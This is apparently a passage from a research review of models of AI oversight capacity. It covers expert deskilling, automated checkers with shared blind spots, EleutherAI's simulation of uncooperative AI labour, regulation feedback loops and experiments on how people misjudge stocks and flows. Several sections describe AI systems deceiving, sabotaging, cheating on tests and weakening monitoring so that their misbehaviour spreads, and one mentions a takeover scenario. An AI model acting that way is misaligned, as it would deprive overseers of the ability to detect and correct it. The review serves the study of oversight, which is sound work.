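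Gan also models the skill of the seniors who remain. A person's ability to evaluate falls by a fixed share each year and rises with the execution work that the person does. Total capacity is the number of seniors times their average skill. This link between practice and skill separates his account from related models of apprenticeship. In the model of Garicano and Rayo (2025), as Gan describes it, the firm decides how many juniors to train, and it trains fewer when AI does the entry-level tasks. The model therefore predicts fewer seniors later but no decline in their skill. Afrouzi and colleagues (2026) include learning by doing in a general-equilibrium model, in which wages adjust across the economy. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in contrast, treat each person's knowledge as given, so in their model automation moves knowledgeable people to harder problems and does not reduce their number.

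In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), a fall in the number of evaluators makes each check more expensive, so checking may later stop being worthwhile even in fields where it is now done properly.

Catalini and colleagues describe a further effect, on experts who already have the skill. When an expert corrects an agent's answer or grades its output, the correction or grade becomes training data. The paper's equation for the growth of knowledge has one term for ordinary research and another equal to β times the hours spent on checking, where β is the fraction of expert judgement that digital systems record. More checking therefore makes more work automatable later, including the experts' own, an effect the paper calls the Codifier's Curse. An expert who refuses to take part gains little, because a colleague with similar knowledge will accept the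 fee.

It is less clear that the curse widens the oversight gap. Records of past failures and corrections also help people check new work faster, as Catalini and colleagues say when they discuss audit trails and incident registries, but the core model leaves this feedback out. Whether the records help the agents or their overseers more is an empirical question.

### What employment data show so far

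To find out whether AI is already reducing execution work, Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET, a database of American occupations, from 0 for pure judging to 100 for pure producing. Entering tax returns into a computer scored 100, and reviewing manuscripts for publication scored 5. On a random sample of 200 tasks, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the average of four human raters. The raters disagreed with one another by 24 points on average, so the distinction between producing and judging is less clear than the equations imply.

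White-collar occupations with more execution work have grown more slowly since at least 2012. An occupation whose execution share was ten percentage points higher grew about 1.4% a year more slowly in both 2016–19 and 2022–25. Gan found no change in this pattern after 2022, but his test could only have detected a change almost as large as the pattern itself, so it could have missed a moderate effect of AI. Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad groups of occupations, such as office support and management. Comparing occupations only within these groups shrinks the estimate by four fifths and makes it statistically insignificant.

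He also looked for a loss of junior jobs in survey data covering 185,061 person-years. People aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations did not become less likely to have a job after 2022, relative to people aged 35 to 64. But the survey covers only people who are working or looking for work, and it assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so it does not count a law graduate who has never had a legal job as an unemployed lawyer. Payroll records, which do capture hiring, show a relative decline among the youngest workers in AI-exposed occupations, but they do not establish that AI caused it.

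The predicted, delayed fall in the number of evaluators could not be tested because the data end in 2025. Gan calculates that, with lags of 6, 10 or 15 years and a loss of practice that began in 2022, senior numbers would start to diverge in 2028 at the earliest. Even then, a fall in numbers would fit any model in which juniors become seniors. Better evidence for the link between practice and skill would be a decline in evaluators' judgment, without a change in their numbers, in the fields that lost their entry-level work first.

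### Why a better checking tool can leave people less prepared

Firms in the Missing Junior Loop neglect training partly because the consequences fall on other firms and later years. Gan and Gan show that even a far-sighted organisation that bears all the consequences of its own mistakes may not keep its people skilled. In their model, human reviewers work with an automated checker that usually functions but is sometimes unavailable. The organisation knows that unused skills fade, and it decides how much to spend on training and on letting people do some of the work by hand.

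Reviewers see imperfect evidence of whether a piece of work contains an error. They raise an alarm when the evidence is strong enough, with a threshold that produces false alarms on 5% of the correct work. Evidence from independent sources adds up:

E = 0.25 + K + C

share of errors detected = Φ(√E − 1.645)

K is what the reviewers' trained skill contributes, C is what the automated checker contributes, and 0.25 is what untrained people would notice. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate.

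Because the sources of evidence add up, one can replace another, and each extra unit of evidence raises detection less when there is already a lot. With a very good checker (C = 16), raising the reviewers' skill from 0.48 to 2.46 increases the share of errors detected from 99.3% to 99.6%. When the checker is out of action, the same increase in skill raises detection from 21.5% to 50%. An organisation that expects its checker to work nearly all the time will pay little for that extra skill.

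Skill carries over from one period to the next as another stock:

K(next period) = 0.85 · K(this period) + new practice and training

Keeping K at 2.46 therefore takes 0.37 units of new skill every period to replace what people forget. Gan and Gan calculated the cheapest policy for checkers of three qualities. The table gives the outcome when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Automated checker | Manual practice kept | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
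|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Averaged over working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15% for the organisation with the weak checker, and its costs are less than half as high. It accepts bad performance during interruptions because they are uncommon and because it can start retraining as soon as one begins. The average share of errors missed is the wrong measure if a single missed error could be catastrophic, or if someone who wants to cause harm can wait for an interruption. Requiring the organisation to be able to detect at least half of all errors at all times would raise its costs by about 15%.

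An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less in reserve. With the medium checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm would detect 23% of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 50%.

These percentages come from invented parameters. Gan and Gan prove only the direction of the effect, in a simplified version with two periods, and the effect can reverse. If the organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate of less than about 2.3% and detects fewer than half the errors, more evidence from one source can make the other more valuable. Reviewers then need a good deal of evidence before they raise an alarm, and a weak checker might supply the part they lack.

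The carry-over equation also shows why retraining people once the checker fails may come too late. Suppose people keep 90% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. To have a skill level of 1 in the last period before help arrives, the organisation must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. A slower training programme requires a larger reserve. Alternatively, reviewers can lower their threshold during an interruption. Accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work would raise the strong-checker organisation's initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, although someone would have to handle the extra alarms.

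### What the models assume about people

| | Gan | Catalini and colleagues | Gan and Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of checking skill | Execution work | Execution work or simulated practice | Manual practice or training |
| Delay before it counts | Years, until a cohort becomes senior | None | One period, or longer in the reserve calculation |
| Why practice declines | Entry-level work falls, by assumption | Agents become cheaper than people | The organisation saves money by reducing it |
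| Automated checking | Covers a fixed share | Cheap, with the same blind spots as the agents | Informative, but sometimes unavailable |

All three models make the doubtful assumption that reviewing an agent's work adds nothing to a person's skill. A developer who reads hundreds of agent-written changes and sees which ones later fail presumably learns something from them. In the earlier example with S = 5, agents take over four fifths of the execution work and experience falls by 80% in the long run. If an hour of reviewing teaches half as much as an hour of execution, and people review whenever they aren't executing tasks themselves, experience falls by 27% instead. How much people learn from reviewing probably depends on whether they form their own judgement first and whether they find out how the case turned out.

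The models also include little about careers. If capable checkers became scarce, a balancing loop should form in which their pay rises and more people want to train. Catalini and colleagues take wages as given, and Gan does not derive the fall in entry from employers' decisions, so neither model shows how strong this loop would be. High pay for seniors would not by itself create junior jobs in which to learn, but it could lead people to pay for their own practice, or lead firms to hire juniors mainly to train them, if the firms expected the juniors to stay.

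### Whether machines can do the checking

The most consequential assumption is that checking will continue to take human time. Catalini and colleagues consider the objection that firms will use AI to check AI. The cost to verify then becomes the lower of the cost of a human check and ξ / K, where ξ is the computation an automated check needs and K is computing power. As K grows, ξ / K approaches zero, so every task becomes affordable to check and the Runaway Risk Zone disappears, at least in theory.

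According to the paper, an AI agent and an AI checker tend to have the same blind spots. If both were trained on similar data, a mistake that one fails to detect will probably get past the other too. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's article about the paper for MIT's business school, Catalini describes the result as a false sense of confidence.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of work contain an error. A checker that catches 80% of errors of every kind leaves 20, and a second independent checker of the same quality leaves 4. If half of the errors instead fall in a blind spot that all the AI systems share, the first checker leaves 60 and the second leaves 52. However many more of these checkers the firm adds, at least 50 errors will remain in work that every checker has approved.

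Even so, the AI checker in the example lets through 60 errors rather than all 100. The Runaway Risk Zone consists of work that no human was going to review, so automated checking is an improvement there despite its blind spots, provided the firm doesn't take the approvals as a reason to use agents more widely or for riskier work. The danger is greater where people already check the work, because replacing a person who catches 80% of all errors with this AI checker would triple the number that get through, from 20 to 60.

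Catalini and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because of how they model alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intend. In their model, alignment decays at a rate that depends on the gap between what agents can do and what people can check, and AI checking multiplies this rate by a factor κ that is much larger than 1. They neither derive nor measure κ. This factor has an effect only if the gap is calculated from human checks alone, which the equations don't specify. If cheap automated checks also count, they close the gap, and κ is multiplied by zero.

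The claim that verification needs people is also partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count any check that can be made measurable, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, as execution and call only the rest verification. They accept that little remains in some fields, such as mathematics, where one can confirm a proof without knowing how the machine found it. Gan argues that some evaluation stays with people because certification and legal liability require a person to answer for the result. This could keep people involved even if machines judged better, though perhaps with as little real review as the batches of claims at Cigna reportedly got.

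Machines can make a large difference without doing all the checking. In Gan's first example, if volume doubled, machines would have to do 47% of the checking instead of 20% to keep the checked share at 60%. After a second doubling they would have to do 54%, and they would never have to do more than 60%, however large the volume became. This is far easier than doubling the number of human evaluators each time. But it works only if the mechanical checks are as good as the human ones they replace, which shared blind spots put in doubt.

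Gan and Gan say their model fails if people and checkers make the same errors, because the evidence from the two would no longer add up. To test for this, they propose that an organisation plant known errors in its work and measure how well its reviewers and the automated checker do, separately and together. If the combined result is worse than the sum of the evidence predicts, the two sources overlap or the reviewers defer too much to the machine. The same approach could presumably compare an AI checker with the agent it monitors. However, planted errors only test for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so a blind spot common to people and machines would stay hidden.

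If the AI checkers turn out to be very good, Gan and Gan's reasoning implies that the organisation would sensibly let its people's skill decline and depend more on the checkers. This may be harmless if the organisation can stop its agents whenever the checkers are unavailable. But stopping the agents doesn't help when a checker is still running but no longer catches errors, for instance because the work has changed since anyone last tested it. Regular tests on new cases could reveal such a failure, but someone must be skilled enough to judge which answers are right.

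## Models of monitoring and regulation racing AI development

If AI systems can do most of the checking, oversight capacity could grow about as fast as the number of agents. This would help only if the AI systems that build and run the checks do so honestly. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), by David Johnston of the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, simulates what happens if a small fraction of these systems is dishonest. Another 2026 model, built at the research programme AI Safety Camp, traces how AI causes public harm, which leads to regulation that slows AI down. In both models, the growth of AI and the attempts to check it affect each other, whereas in the staffing model the load grew at the same rate however well the firm coped.

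### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

AI systems already do some of the work of developing their successors. EleutherAI divides this labour into cooperative labour, which tends to make later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which tends to make them harder to oversee and correct. It classifies each task separately, so if a system misbehaves in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour counts as uncooperative. A task is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it, even if nobody notices at the time.

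Each pool produces more of its own kind, since new systems inherit data, tools and behaviour from old ones. People and cooperative AI systems also produce some uncooperative labour by accident ("leakage" in the model). For example, a developer who rewards a system for passing tests might unintentionally teach it to cheat on them. The model has no leakage in the other direction, because mistakes are unlikely to make a system more cooperative.

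In the model, people and cooperative AI systems look for misbehaviour and fix it. The model tracks documented problems that are not yet fixed (b), fixed problems (s), and failure surfaces (e), which are ways of misbehaving that monitoring does not cover.

observed fraction = (b + s) / (b + s + e)

fixed fraction = s / (b + s + e)

In the central case, monitoring covers 50% of misbehaviour at the start, and fixes cover 28%. Only fixes hold back the uncooperative pool. The share u of AI labour that is uncooperative moves towards its share of new labour:

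u' = γ · (F_u / F − u)

F_u = (1 − fixed fraction) · (k · (1 − u) + k · h + p · u)

F is all new AI labour, F_u is the uncooperative part of it, and γ is the speed at which new systems replace old ones. k is the leakage rate, which is equal for people and AI systems in the central case, and h is human labour divided by AI labour. The last term, p · u, represents the uncooperative pool reproducing itself, which it does as effectively as the cooperative pool when p = 1.

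The three stocks change as follows:

b' = c · (1 − u + h) / F − ρ · b − b

s' = ρ · b − s

e' = c₀ + a · c · u / F − e

Cooperative AI systems and people document problems at rate c and fix them at rate ρ. New failure surfaces arrive at rate c₀ because AI systems are doing more and more varied work. Uncooperative labour adds more, and the parameter *a* measures its skill at evasion relative to cooperative labour's skill at monitoring. The last term in each equation subtracts the stock itself because the model measures all three stocks per unit of AI labour. As AI labour grows, developers have to keep finding and fixing problems to maintain the same coverage.

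The prime stands for the change while AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7, so the model measures time by AI growth rather than in years.

### How growth dilutes human labour

EleutherAI assumes for simplicity that the human workforce stays at its current size. It estimates that AI now speeds up AI developers by about 20%, which puts the ratio of human to AI labour (h) at 5. Each doubling of AI labour halves h, so human and AI labour are equal after 2.3 doublings, or about a year if AI labour doubles every five months. When AI labour is 100 times as large as human labour, people contribute about 1% of the total.

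In the central case, this dilution makes the uncooperative share start to rise. At present, leakage makes up about 6% of new labour, and the uncooperative pool adds only 0.8% by reproducing itself, because it is tiny compared with total human and AI labour. Fixes remove 28% of this combined 7%, leaving 5%, which equals the current uncooperative share. Without a significant human contribution, the same pool would reproduce itself as 5% of new labour instead of 0.8%. Leakage would bring this to 11%, and about 8% would remain after fixes, above the current 5%.

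As the share of tasks with misbehaviour rises, more labour goes into evasion and less into monitoring. The share settles near 25%. The equations imply that monitoring then covers only about 34% of misbehaviour, so audits would find it in about 8% of tasks. If coverage had stayed at 50%, the share would have settled near 16%, so weakened monitoring accounts for about nine of the 25 percentage points.

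EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk and trusts the model less beyond that point. The model leaves out the possibilities that a large uncooperative pool might attack the cooperative one directly and that alarmed developers might move resources into safety. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence that the share would rise above 10% than that it would stop at 25%. In the central case, the share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, and takes more than five years after that point to reach 20%.

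Improving human accuracy or monitoring alone does not prevent this, because every term that involves people is multiplied by h, which shrinks towards zero. This result assumes a fixed workforce. If people kept supplying half of all labour, the same equations would put the long-run share at about 7%. But the number of people would have to double every five months, and in the staffing model even yearly doubling was hard to keep up with.

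### More monitoring or faster fixing

About three times as much monitoring brings the long-run share below 10%, and so does fixing documented problems about six times as fast. The equations show why these very different efforts have the same result. Once the stocks have settled,

fixed fraction = observed fraction · ρ / (1 + ρ)

With triple monitoring, developers observe about 69% of misbehaviour and have fixed 56% of what they observe. With sixfold fixing, they observe 44% and have fixed 88% of that. In both cases, they have fixed about 39% of all misbehaviour, which is enough to hold the share at 10%. Faster fixing soon reaches a limit because developers can fix only the problems they have observed, so even instant fixes would leave a share of about 8%.

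EleutherAI concludes that safety needs roughly three times its present investment. Even if the model is right, this may be too low, because tripling the monitoring could cost more than triple the money. In the same work, EleutherAI considers it plausible that research output grows with the square root of effort, in which case tripling the output would take nine times the effort.

In the model, the speed of AI progress also does not affect the final uncooperative share. Faster growth produces the same path in less time, because monitoring and fixing are assumed to speed up along with AI labour. EleutherAI estimates the fix rate from calendar time. Known kinds of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models halved about every four months, and dividing AI labour's doubling time of five months by this gives ρ of about 1.27. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months and fixes still took as long as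 before, ρ would be half as large and, with everything else unchanged, the uncooperative share would rise to 100%. Speed therefore matters a great deal if part of the fixing has to wait for people, such as when someone has to be trained, a committee has to approve a change or a regulator has to investigate.

### How much depends on guesses

| Assumption | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour today | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's monitors reported deception rates of 1.6% to 4.8%, depending on the model; Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated tasks |
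| Observed fraction today | 50% | Judgement, within a range of 30–90% |
| Leakage (k) | 6.2% | Calculated on the assumption that today's uncooperative share is stable |
| Fix rate (ρ) | 1.27 | Five sets of audit scores published by Anthropic |
| Advantage of evasion (a) | 2 | Judgement |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour (p) | 1 | Starting point, with no direct measurement |
| Doubling time of AI labour | 5 months | Between estimates from revenue and from computing power |

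The starting share of 5% is the first number divided by the second, and both are uncertain. Google DeepMind's rate fell to a fraction of a percent in more realistic simulations, while cheating may be more common on the difficult problems that AI developers work on.

Leakage matters most. Halving it, with everything else at its central value, lowers the long-run share from 25% to about 10%. The calculation from current data gives some support to the leakage rate for human developers, but the central case simply assumes that AI developers leak at the same rate. They might be more careful than people, or their mistakes might be harder to notice.

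EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven of its parameters drawn at random. In 35% of these simulations, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run. This figure depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so it is not the probability that things will go well. For AI leakage, 82% of the draws were between 0.6% and 22%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the rest were between 22% and 95%. About 37% of all draws therefore had leakage below 3%, which is roughly the level needed for safety in the central case. If the range had started at 2% instead of 0.6%, only 14% of draws would have been below 3%.

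EleutherAI publishes a long list of the model's weaknesses, some of which make its results too pessimistic and others too optimistic. In the model, all misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which is mostly untrue today. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The model also keeps the rates of leakage and reproduction constant, although uncooperative systems might occasionally discover a new way to spread. Letting these rates fluctuate reduced the proportion of worlds that ended well from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large the fluctuations were.

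The model also assumes that fixes never affect cooperative labour by mistake. Real monitors raise false alarms, and each one takes up somebody's time or blocks useful work, so the model isn't suited to estimating the burden of control. And it makes every fix depend on observation, although a sandbox can prevent damage from misbehaviour that nobody has noticed.

### What a clean record can prove

Developers can see only the part of the uncooperative share that their audits detect, so EleutherAI examines how well that part predicts whether a world ends well. One simple test is to check, when AI labour equals human labour, whether observed misbehaviour is above today's level. Of the sampled worlds at or below today's level, 60% end well, compared with 29% of the others. If developers wait to check until AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79% and 22%.

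These percentages imply that only about a fifth of the worlds pass the earlier test, and that roughly two thirds of those that end well fail it. A government that treated every failure as proof of disaster would therefore often be wrong. Nor can a pass, or any clean record, prove that AI development is safe, because for every sampled path that ends well, there is one that ends badly whose observed misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely. A high observed rate can still show that development is unsafe, since an observed rate of 20% means that the true rate is at least 20%.

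The warning signs are more useful when the share of uncooperative systems rises suddenly. If audits detect a tenth of all misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 5% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 0.5% to 5%, which would be hard to miss. Uncooperative systems could later develop ways to avoid detection, but that takes work, and the increase is visible in the meantime. A gradual rise gives them time to weaken monitoring while it is happening.

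*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of an AI takeover, includes a sudden change of this kind. EleutherAI represents it with leakage of 90%. At that level, increasing both monitoring and the fix rate 30-fold still leaves the share at just over 10%. This result depends heavily on the 90% assumption, which the scenario does not state.

Better measurements could replace some of the guesses. EleutherAI proposes testing old AI systems again with newer audits. Suppose an audit found misbehaviour in 2% of a system's tasks, and later audits of the same system found 3%, 3.8% and finally 4%, with no further increase. The true rate would probably be about 4%, which would mean the original audit detected about half of the misbehaviour. Developers would have to preserve old systems, audits and examples of the systems' work. The estimate would also come late, possibly after the system's successors had taken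 over its work.

Some data of this kind already exist. Anthropic has repeatedly scored the same AI systems with newer versions of an automated audit, and the scores for misbehaviour tend to rise. The model predicts this, but so would almost any theory in which audits improve. Anthropic also changed the AI judge that assigns the scores, so some of the rise could come from stricter judging. It would be stronger evidence for the model if the scores of old systems levelled off, provided the audits tested those systems on the kind of work they actually did.

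### Regulation as a limit on growth

The EleutherAI model holds policy fixed, whereas *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, 2026) makes policy its main subject. According to the project description in *AI Safety Camp 11*, the aim was to map possible routes to an international treaty that would pause AI development.

The model has three layers. The Reality layer contains the technology and the market that drive AI development. These cause present harms and raise the risk of future ones, and these harms and risks make up the Perception layer. In the Response layer, public concern and activism push for domestic and international regulation, and industry lobbying pushes against it. Regulation then slows development in the Reality layer, which completes a balancing loop.

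Several reinforcing loops work against monitoring and regulation. Better AI attracts investment and helps developers build the next generation. As the economy comes to depend on AI, a pause would do more economic harm, so companies have more money and more reason to lobby against one. Better AI also helps safety research, but the same advances make systems that may not do what people intend more powerful.

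Most quantities in the model run from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence, at which point many of the assumptions no longer hold. The model represents harm as a smooth "incident rate", although public anger tends to follow rare, widely reported events. It is therefore better suited to studying a slow build-up of pressure than a single disaster that changes the law within months.

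### When limits catch up with capability

Alongside the full model, WillPetillo and colleagues built a very small model of a self-reinforcing process and something that limits it. The growing quantity, which they call "capacity", is AI capability here. Capability levels off only if the gap between capability and its limits is converted into new limits faster than capability accelerates. If the two rates are equal, capability grows linearly, and if the conversion is slower, it grows exponentially.

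A simple pair of equations behaves this way. Let C be capability and L be the strength of the limits, both in the same units.

dC/dt = r · (C − L)

dL/dt = k · (C − L)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the growth of the gap:

d(C − L)/dt = (r − k) · (C − L)

If k is larger than r, the gap shrinks towards zero and both C and L level off. If k is smaller, the gap grows forever. The table compares strong regulation (k = 0.8) with weak regulation (k = 0.4). Both cases start with a capability of 100 and no limits, and r is 0.5 a year.

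| Year | Capability, strong regulation | Limits, strong regulation | Capability, weak regulation | Limits, weak regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 229 | 207 | 424 | 259 |
| 10 | 258 | 253 | 959 | 687 |
| 20 | 266 | 266 | 3,295 | 2,556 |

Strong regulation stops capability growth at about 267. Weak regulation slows growth but never stops it; without any limits, capability would reach almost 15,000 in ten years. The weak case also produces far more regulation than the strong one. A government in the right-hand columns that judged its progress by the amount of regulation would think it was doing well and miss that the gap had almost tripled by year 10.

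Where a real government falls relative to this threshold depends on how much of the initial concern survives the political process. People have to notice a harm and care about it, politicians have to respond, and agencies have to enforce the result. If there are four such steps and each passes on 80% of the pressure, only 41% is left, which reduces k from 0.8 to 0.33 and turns strong regulation into weak. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore value measures that remove or shorten a step, such as transparency laws, even if they look mild. Some steps might instead amplify the pressure, for instance if the public takes one incident as a sign of worse to come or if politicians act before voters demand it.

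These equations contain no delay, and a delay can change the outcome even when k is larger than r. If the first limits took two years to arrive, capability would first grow freely from 100 to 272, which is already above the level at which strong regulation would have stopped it without the delay. With any delay longer than about 1.4 years, C and L would overshoot each other by more and more instead of settling. Real capability is unlikely to swing in this way, but the calculation shows that strong regulation can fail because it responds to old information.

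Limits can also come from the companies that use AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of cyber risk in which some firms' controls are too weak for the most capable AI systems, so deploying one would reduce the firm's value. Such a firm may gain more by limiting the damage from a breach than by buying a better system, which gives it a reason to slow down without being required to. This incentive is weaker when the damage falls on other people, which is the usual argument for regulation.

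### Does a simulation make guesses look precise?

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that it puts exact numbers on poorly understood concepts. "Public grievance", for example, has no natural unit, but giving it a value of 0.6 and plotting it on a graph makes it look measured. The objection is especially strong for AI governance, where a model has to combine many uncertain and controversial claims.

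WillPetillo and colleagues reply that being specific is different from being confident. They found that writing down a calculation exposed assumptions they had never examined and made them less certain. They regard the causal diagram as the main product and use the simulation mostly to check whether the diagram makes sense. Someone who disagrees with the output can look for the arrow or number responsible, which is harder with an argument in prose. They also cite *Lenses of Control*, an essay that distinguishes designers who understand a whole field and choose a goal within it from designers who see only a narrow slice of the world and set off consequences far beyond it. On this view, a model of AI governance covers only part of a system too large to specify.

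The reply is convincing as an account of what the modellers learned, but less so for the activists and policymakers they hope will use the model, because they see the finished graph without having worked through the doubts. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because the modellers reconsider the model's logic when it produces an outcome that seems implausible. This catches mistakes, but it also makes the model less likely to contradict what they already believe. *Lenses of Control* argues that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence is not to build it, and a team that started from a different view might well have drawn different loops.

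Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs over reasonable ranges to see which conclusions hold, would help with part of the problem. WillPetillo and colleagues call it the natural next step, but they had neither the time nor the tools to take it. In the small model above, with r at 0.5, one could try every value of k from 0.3 to 0.8. Capability would escape the limits whenever k was below 0.5 and level off whenever it was above 0.5, whatever the starting capability. Researchers would then know to spend their time estimating k and r.

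It would not show them what k is, or whether the equations are right. EleutherAI varied its inputs, but its 35% still depends on the ranges it chose and on a model structure in which the human workforce never grows. Testing other structures is more work but can matter more, as the calculation with a constant human half showed. A conclusion deserves more trust if it holds under both kinds of change. The conclusion that monitoring must keep growing as AI does meets that test, but the conclusion that it must be three times its present size does not.

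### Related models of AI-written code

Few other simulations deal with the subject. The *Conference Proceedings* of the International System Dynamics Conference (2026) list hundreds of papers, including one on AI agents in policy feedback and one on nations' control of agentic AI, but no title mentions the capacity to oversee AI. The closest work is about software, where AI systems produce code faster than people can put it in order.

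Anderson, Parker and Tan, in *Generative AI and Software Quality Dynamics* (2026), built a model from interviews with software engineers and earlier research. Its main stock is technical debt, the accumulated flaws and shortcuts in a program that will need attention later. In the model, AI tools make programmers more productive at first, but relying on them too heavily makes this debt grow faster, which raises maintenance costs and eventually reduces revenue. Kota's dissertation, *Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also uses system dynamics but is more optimistic. In that model, teams can offset the drawbacks if they refine the generated code sufficiently and also use AI for testing and documentation. The two results are compatible because in both models the outcome depends on how much of the time saved goes back into checking.

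Neither of them is mainly about the checkers' own abilities. *The AI Quality Paradox*, known here from an abstract reposted on a site for programmers, does include them. It describes a team's capacity to validate code, σ, as a stock that AI-written code erodes and quality assurance restores. Its two rates combine into

dσ/dt = η · (1 − σ) − γ · v / σ

Here η is the strength of quality assurance and γ · v is the pressure from AI-written code (this γ is unrelated to the one in the EleutherAI model). Erosion speeds up as σ falls, creating a reinforcing loop. For σ to hold steady, η · σ · (1 − σ) must equal γ · v. Since σ · (1 − σ) is at most 1/4, this is possible only if η is at least 4 · γ · v.

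With η = 0.5 and γ · v = 0.1, validation capacity settles at about 72% of its maximum. If the pressure rises by a quarter, to 0.125, the team is at the threshold, and any further increase makes its capacity collapse. A manager who watched only the early, gradual decline would have little warning. Even if the pressure returned to 0.1, a team whose capacity had already fallen below 28% would continue to decline.

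The abstract reports fitting the model to about 1.6 million records of file changes, and estimates that AI-assisted code erodes validation capacity about 12 times as fast as human code. But these records only show which files people changed and don't measure how well anyone understood them. The threshold follows from the assumed form of the equation. Finding out whether real teams have one would require testing reviewers directly, before and after a large increase in AI-written code.

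## Experiments on how people misjudge stocks and delays

A firm that foresees an oversight gap can start hiring before the gap opens. To foresee it, managers have to judge how hiring, departures and a training delay will change the number of trained overseers while the load keeps growing. Experiments suggest that people find such problems hard, and many make mistakes even when there is a single stock, no delay and nothing to calculate. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from weak reasoning and how much from the way the experimenters posed the questions.

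### A bathtub on paper

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students at MIT's business school graphs of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub. More than half of the students had a first degree in engineering, computer science, mathematics or the sciences, and essentially all had taken calculus. Some received the same graphs described as cash flowing into and out of a firm's bank account.

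In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres and drains at a constant 50 litres a second. The inflow alternates between 75 and 25 litres a second every four seconds, starting at 75. The tub therefore gains 25 litres a second at first, and its volume rises in a straight line from 100 to 200 litres, then falls back to 100 over the next four seconds.

Booth Sweeney and Sterman scored each drawing on seven features, such as whether the water rises whenever more flows in than out. The average score was 77%, though a fifth of the students got that basic feature wrong. In a harder version, the inflow rises and falls in straight lines, so the water level follows a curve, and the average score dropped to 48%. These averages overstate how well the students did, because a drawing could earn most of the marks and still be wrong. Only 63% got the size of the changes right in the easier version,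 and only 28% got the slope of the curve right in the harder one, so the share of fully correct drawings can't have been higher than that in either version.

The errors do not look like arithmetic mistakes. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote down the correct equations for the harder version, then drew a curve unrelated to them. Students with a technical education scored better on the easier version, but not clearly better on the harder one.

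### The department store

Drawing a curve takes skill, so a test that asked only for a time would measure people's understanding of stocks more directly. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed people a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes, and asked when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the store was fullest and emptiest.

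Answering requires no addition. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter afterward, so the store is fullest at minute 13. The area between the two lines is visibly larger after minute 13 than before it, so the store loses more people than it had gained and is emptiest at the end.

The 173 participants were graduate students, mostly from MIT, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost all of them could read the graph, with 96% finding the minute when the most people entered and 95% the minute when the most people left. But only 44% found the minute when the store was fullest, and 31% the minute when it was emptiest. The most common wrong answer for the fullest minute, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. The store was filling fastest then, and it kept filling for another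 five minutes. A manager would make the same mistake by supposing that a firm has the most overseers in the year when it hires the most.

Cronin and colleagues call this stock-flow failure, which means misjudging how a stock behaves even when its inflow and outflow are in plain view.

### Simpler graphs, familiar stories and rewards

Cronin and colleagues then tested whether students did poorly because 30 minutes of data were too much to take in or because line graphs were confusing. They also tested whether a more familiar story or a reason to try harder would help.

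| Version of the task | Participants | Found the fullest point | Found the emptiest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIT graduate students* | | | |
| 12 minutes of data, line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| 12 minutes, bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| 12 minutes, table of numbers | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes, written out in sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| *Carnegie Mellon undergraduates* | | | |
| Department store | 18 | 22% | 17% |
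| Water in a bathtub | 13 | 23% | 31% |
| Distance between two cars | 16 | 38% | 31% |
| *George Mason undergraduates* | | | |
| No reward | 37 | 19% | 22% |
| Reward, first attempt | 32 | 16% | 13% |

The groups came from different universities, so comparisons make sense only within each block. None of the changes produced a clear improvement. The bar graph came closest. Scores on the fullest minute were 17 percentage points higher with it than with the line graph, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The evidence on familiar stories is weak because only 13 people saw the bathtub version, too few to detect a moderate benefit. Cronin and Gonzalez, in *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, likewise found that neither familiarity nor motivation helped.

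As an incentive, students could go home as soon as all four answers were right, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. The task normally took less than ten minutes. After each attempt the experimenter marked the wrong answers without explaining them. Many students expressed disbelief when told that their first answers were wrong. Only 28% had found the fullest minute by the second attempt. By the seventh, 81% had, but the rest were still wrong when the hour ended. Some of the improvement may have come from ruling out minutes already marked wrong, so it is poor evidence that the students came to understand the problem.

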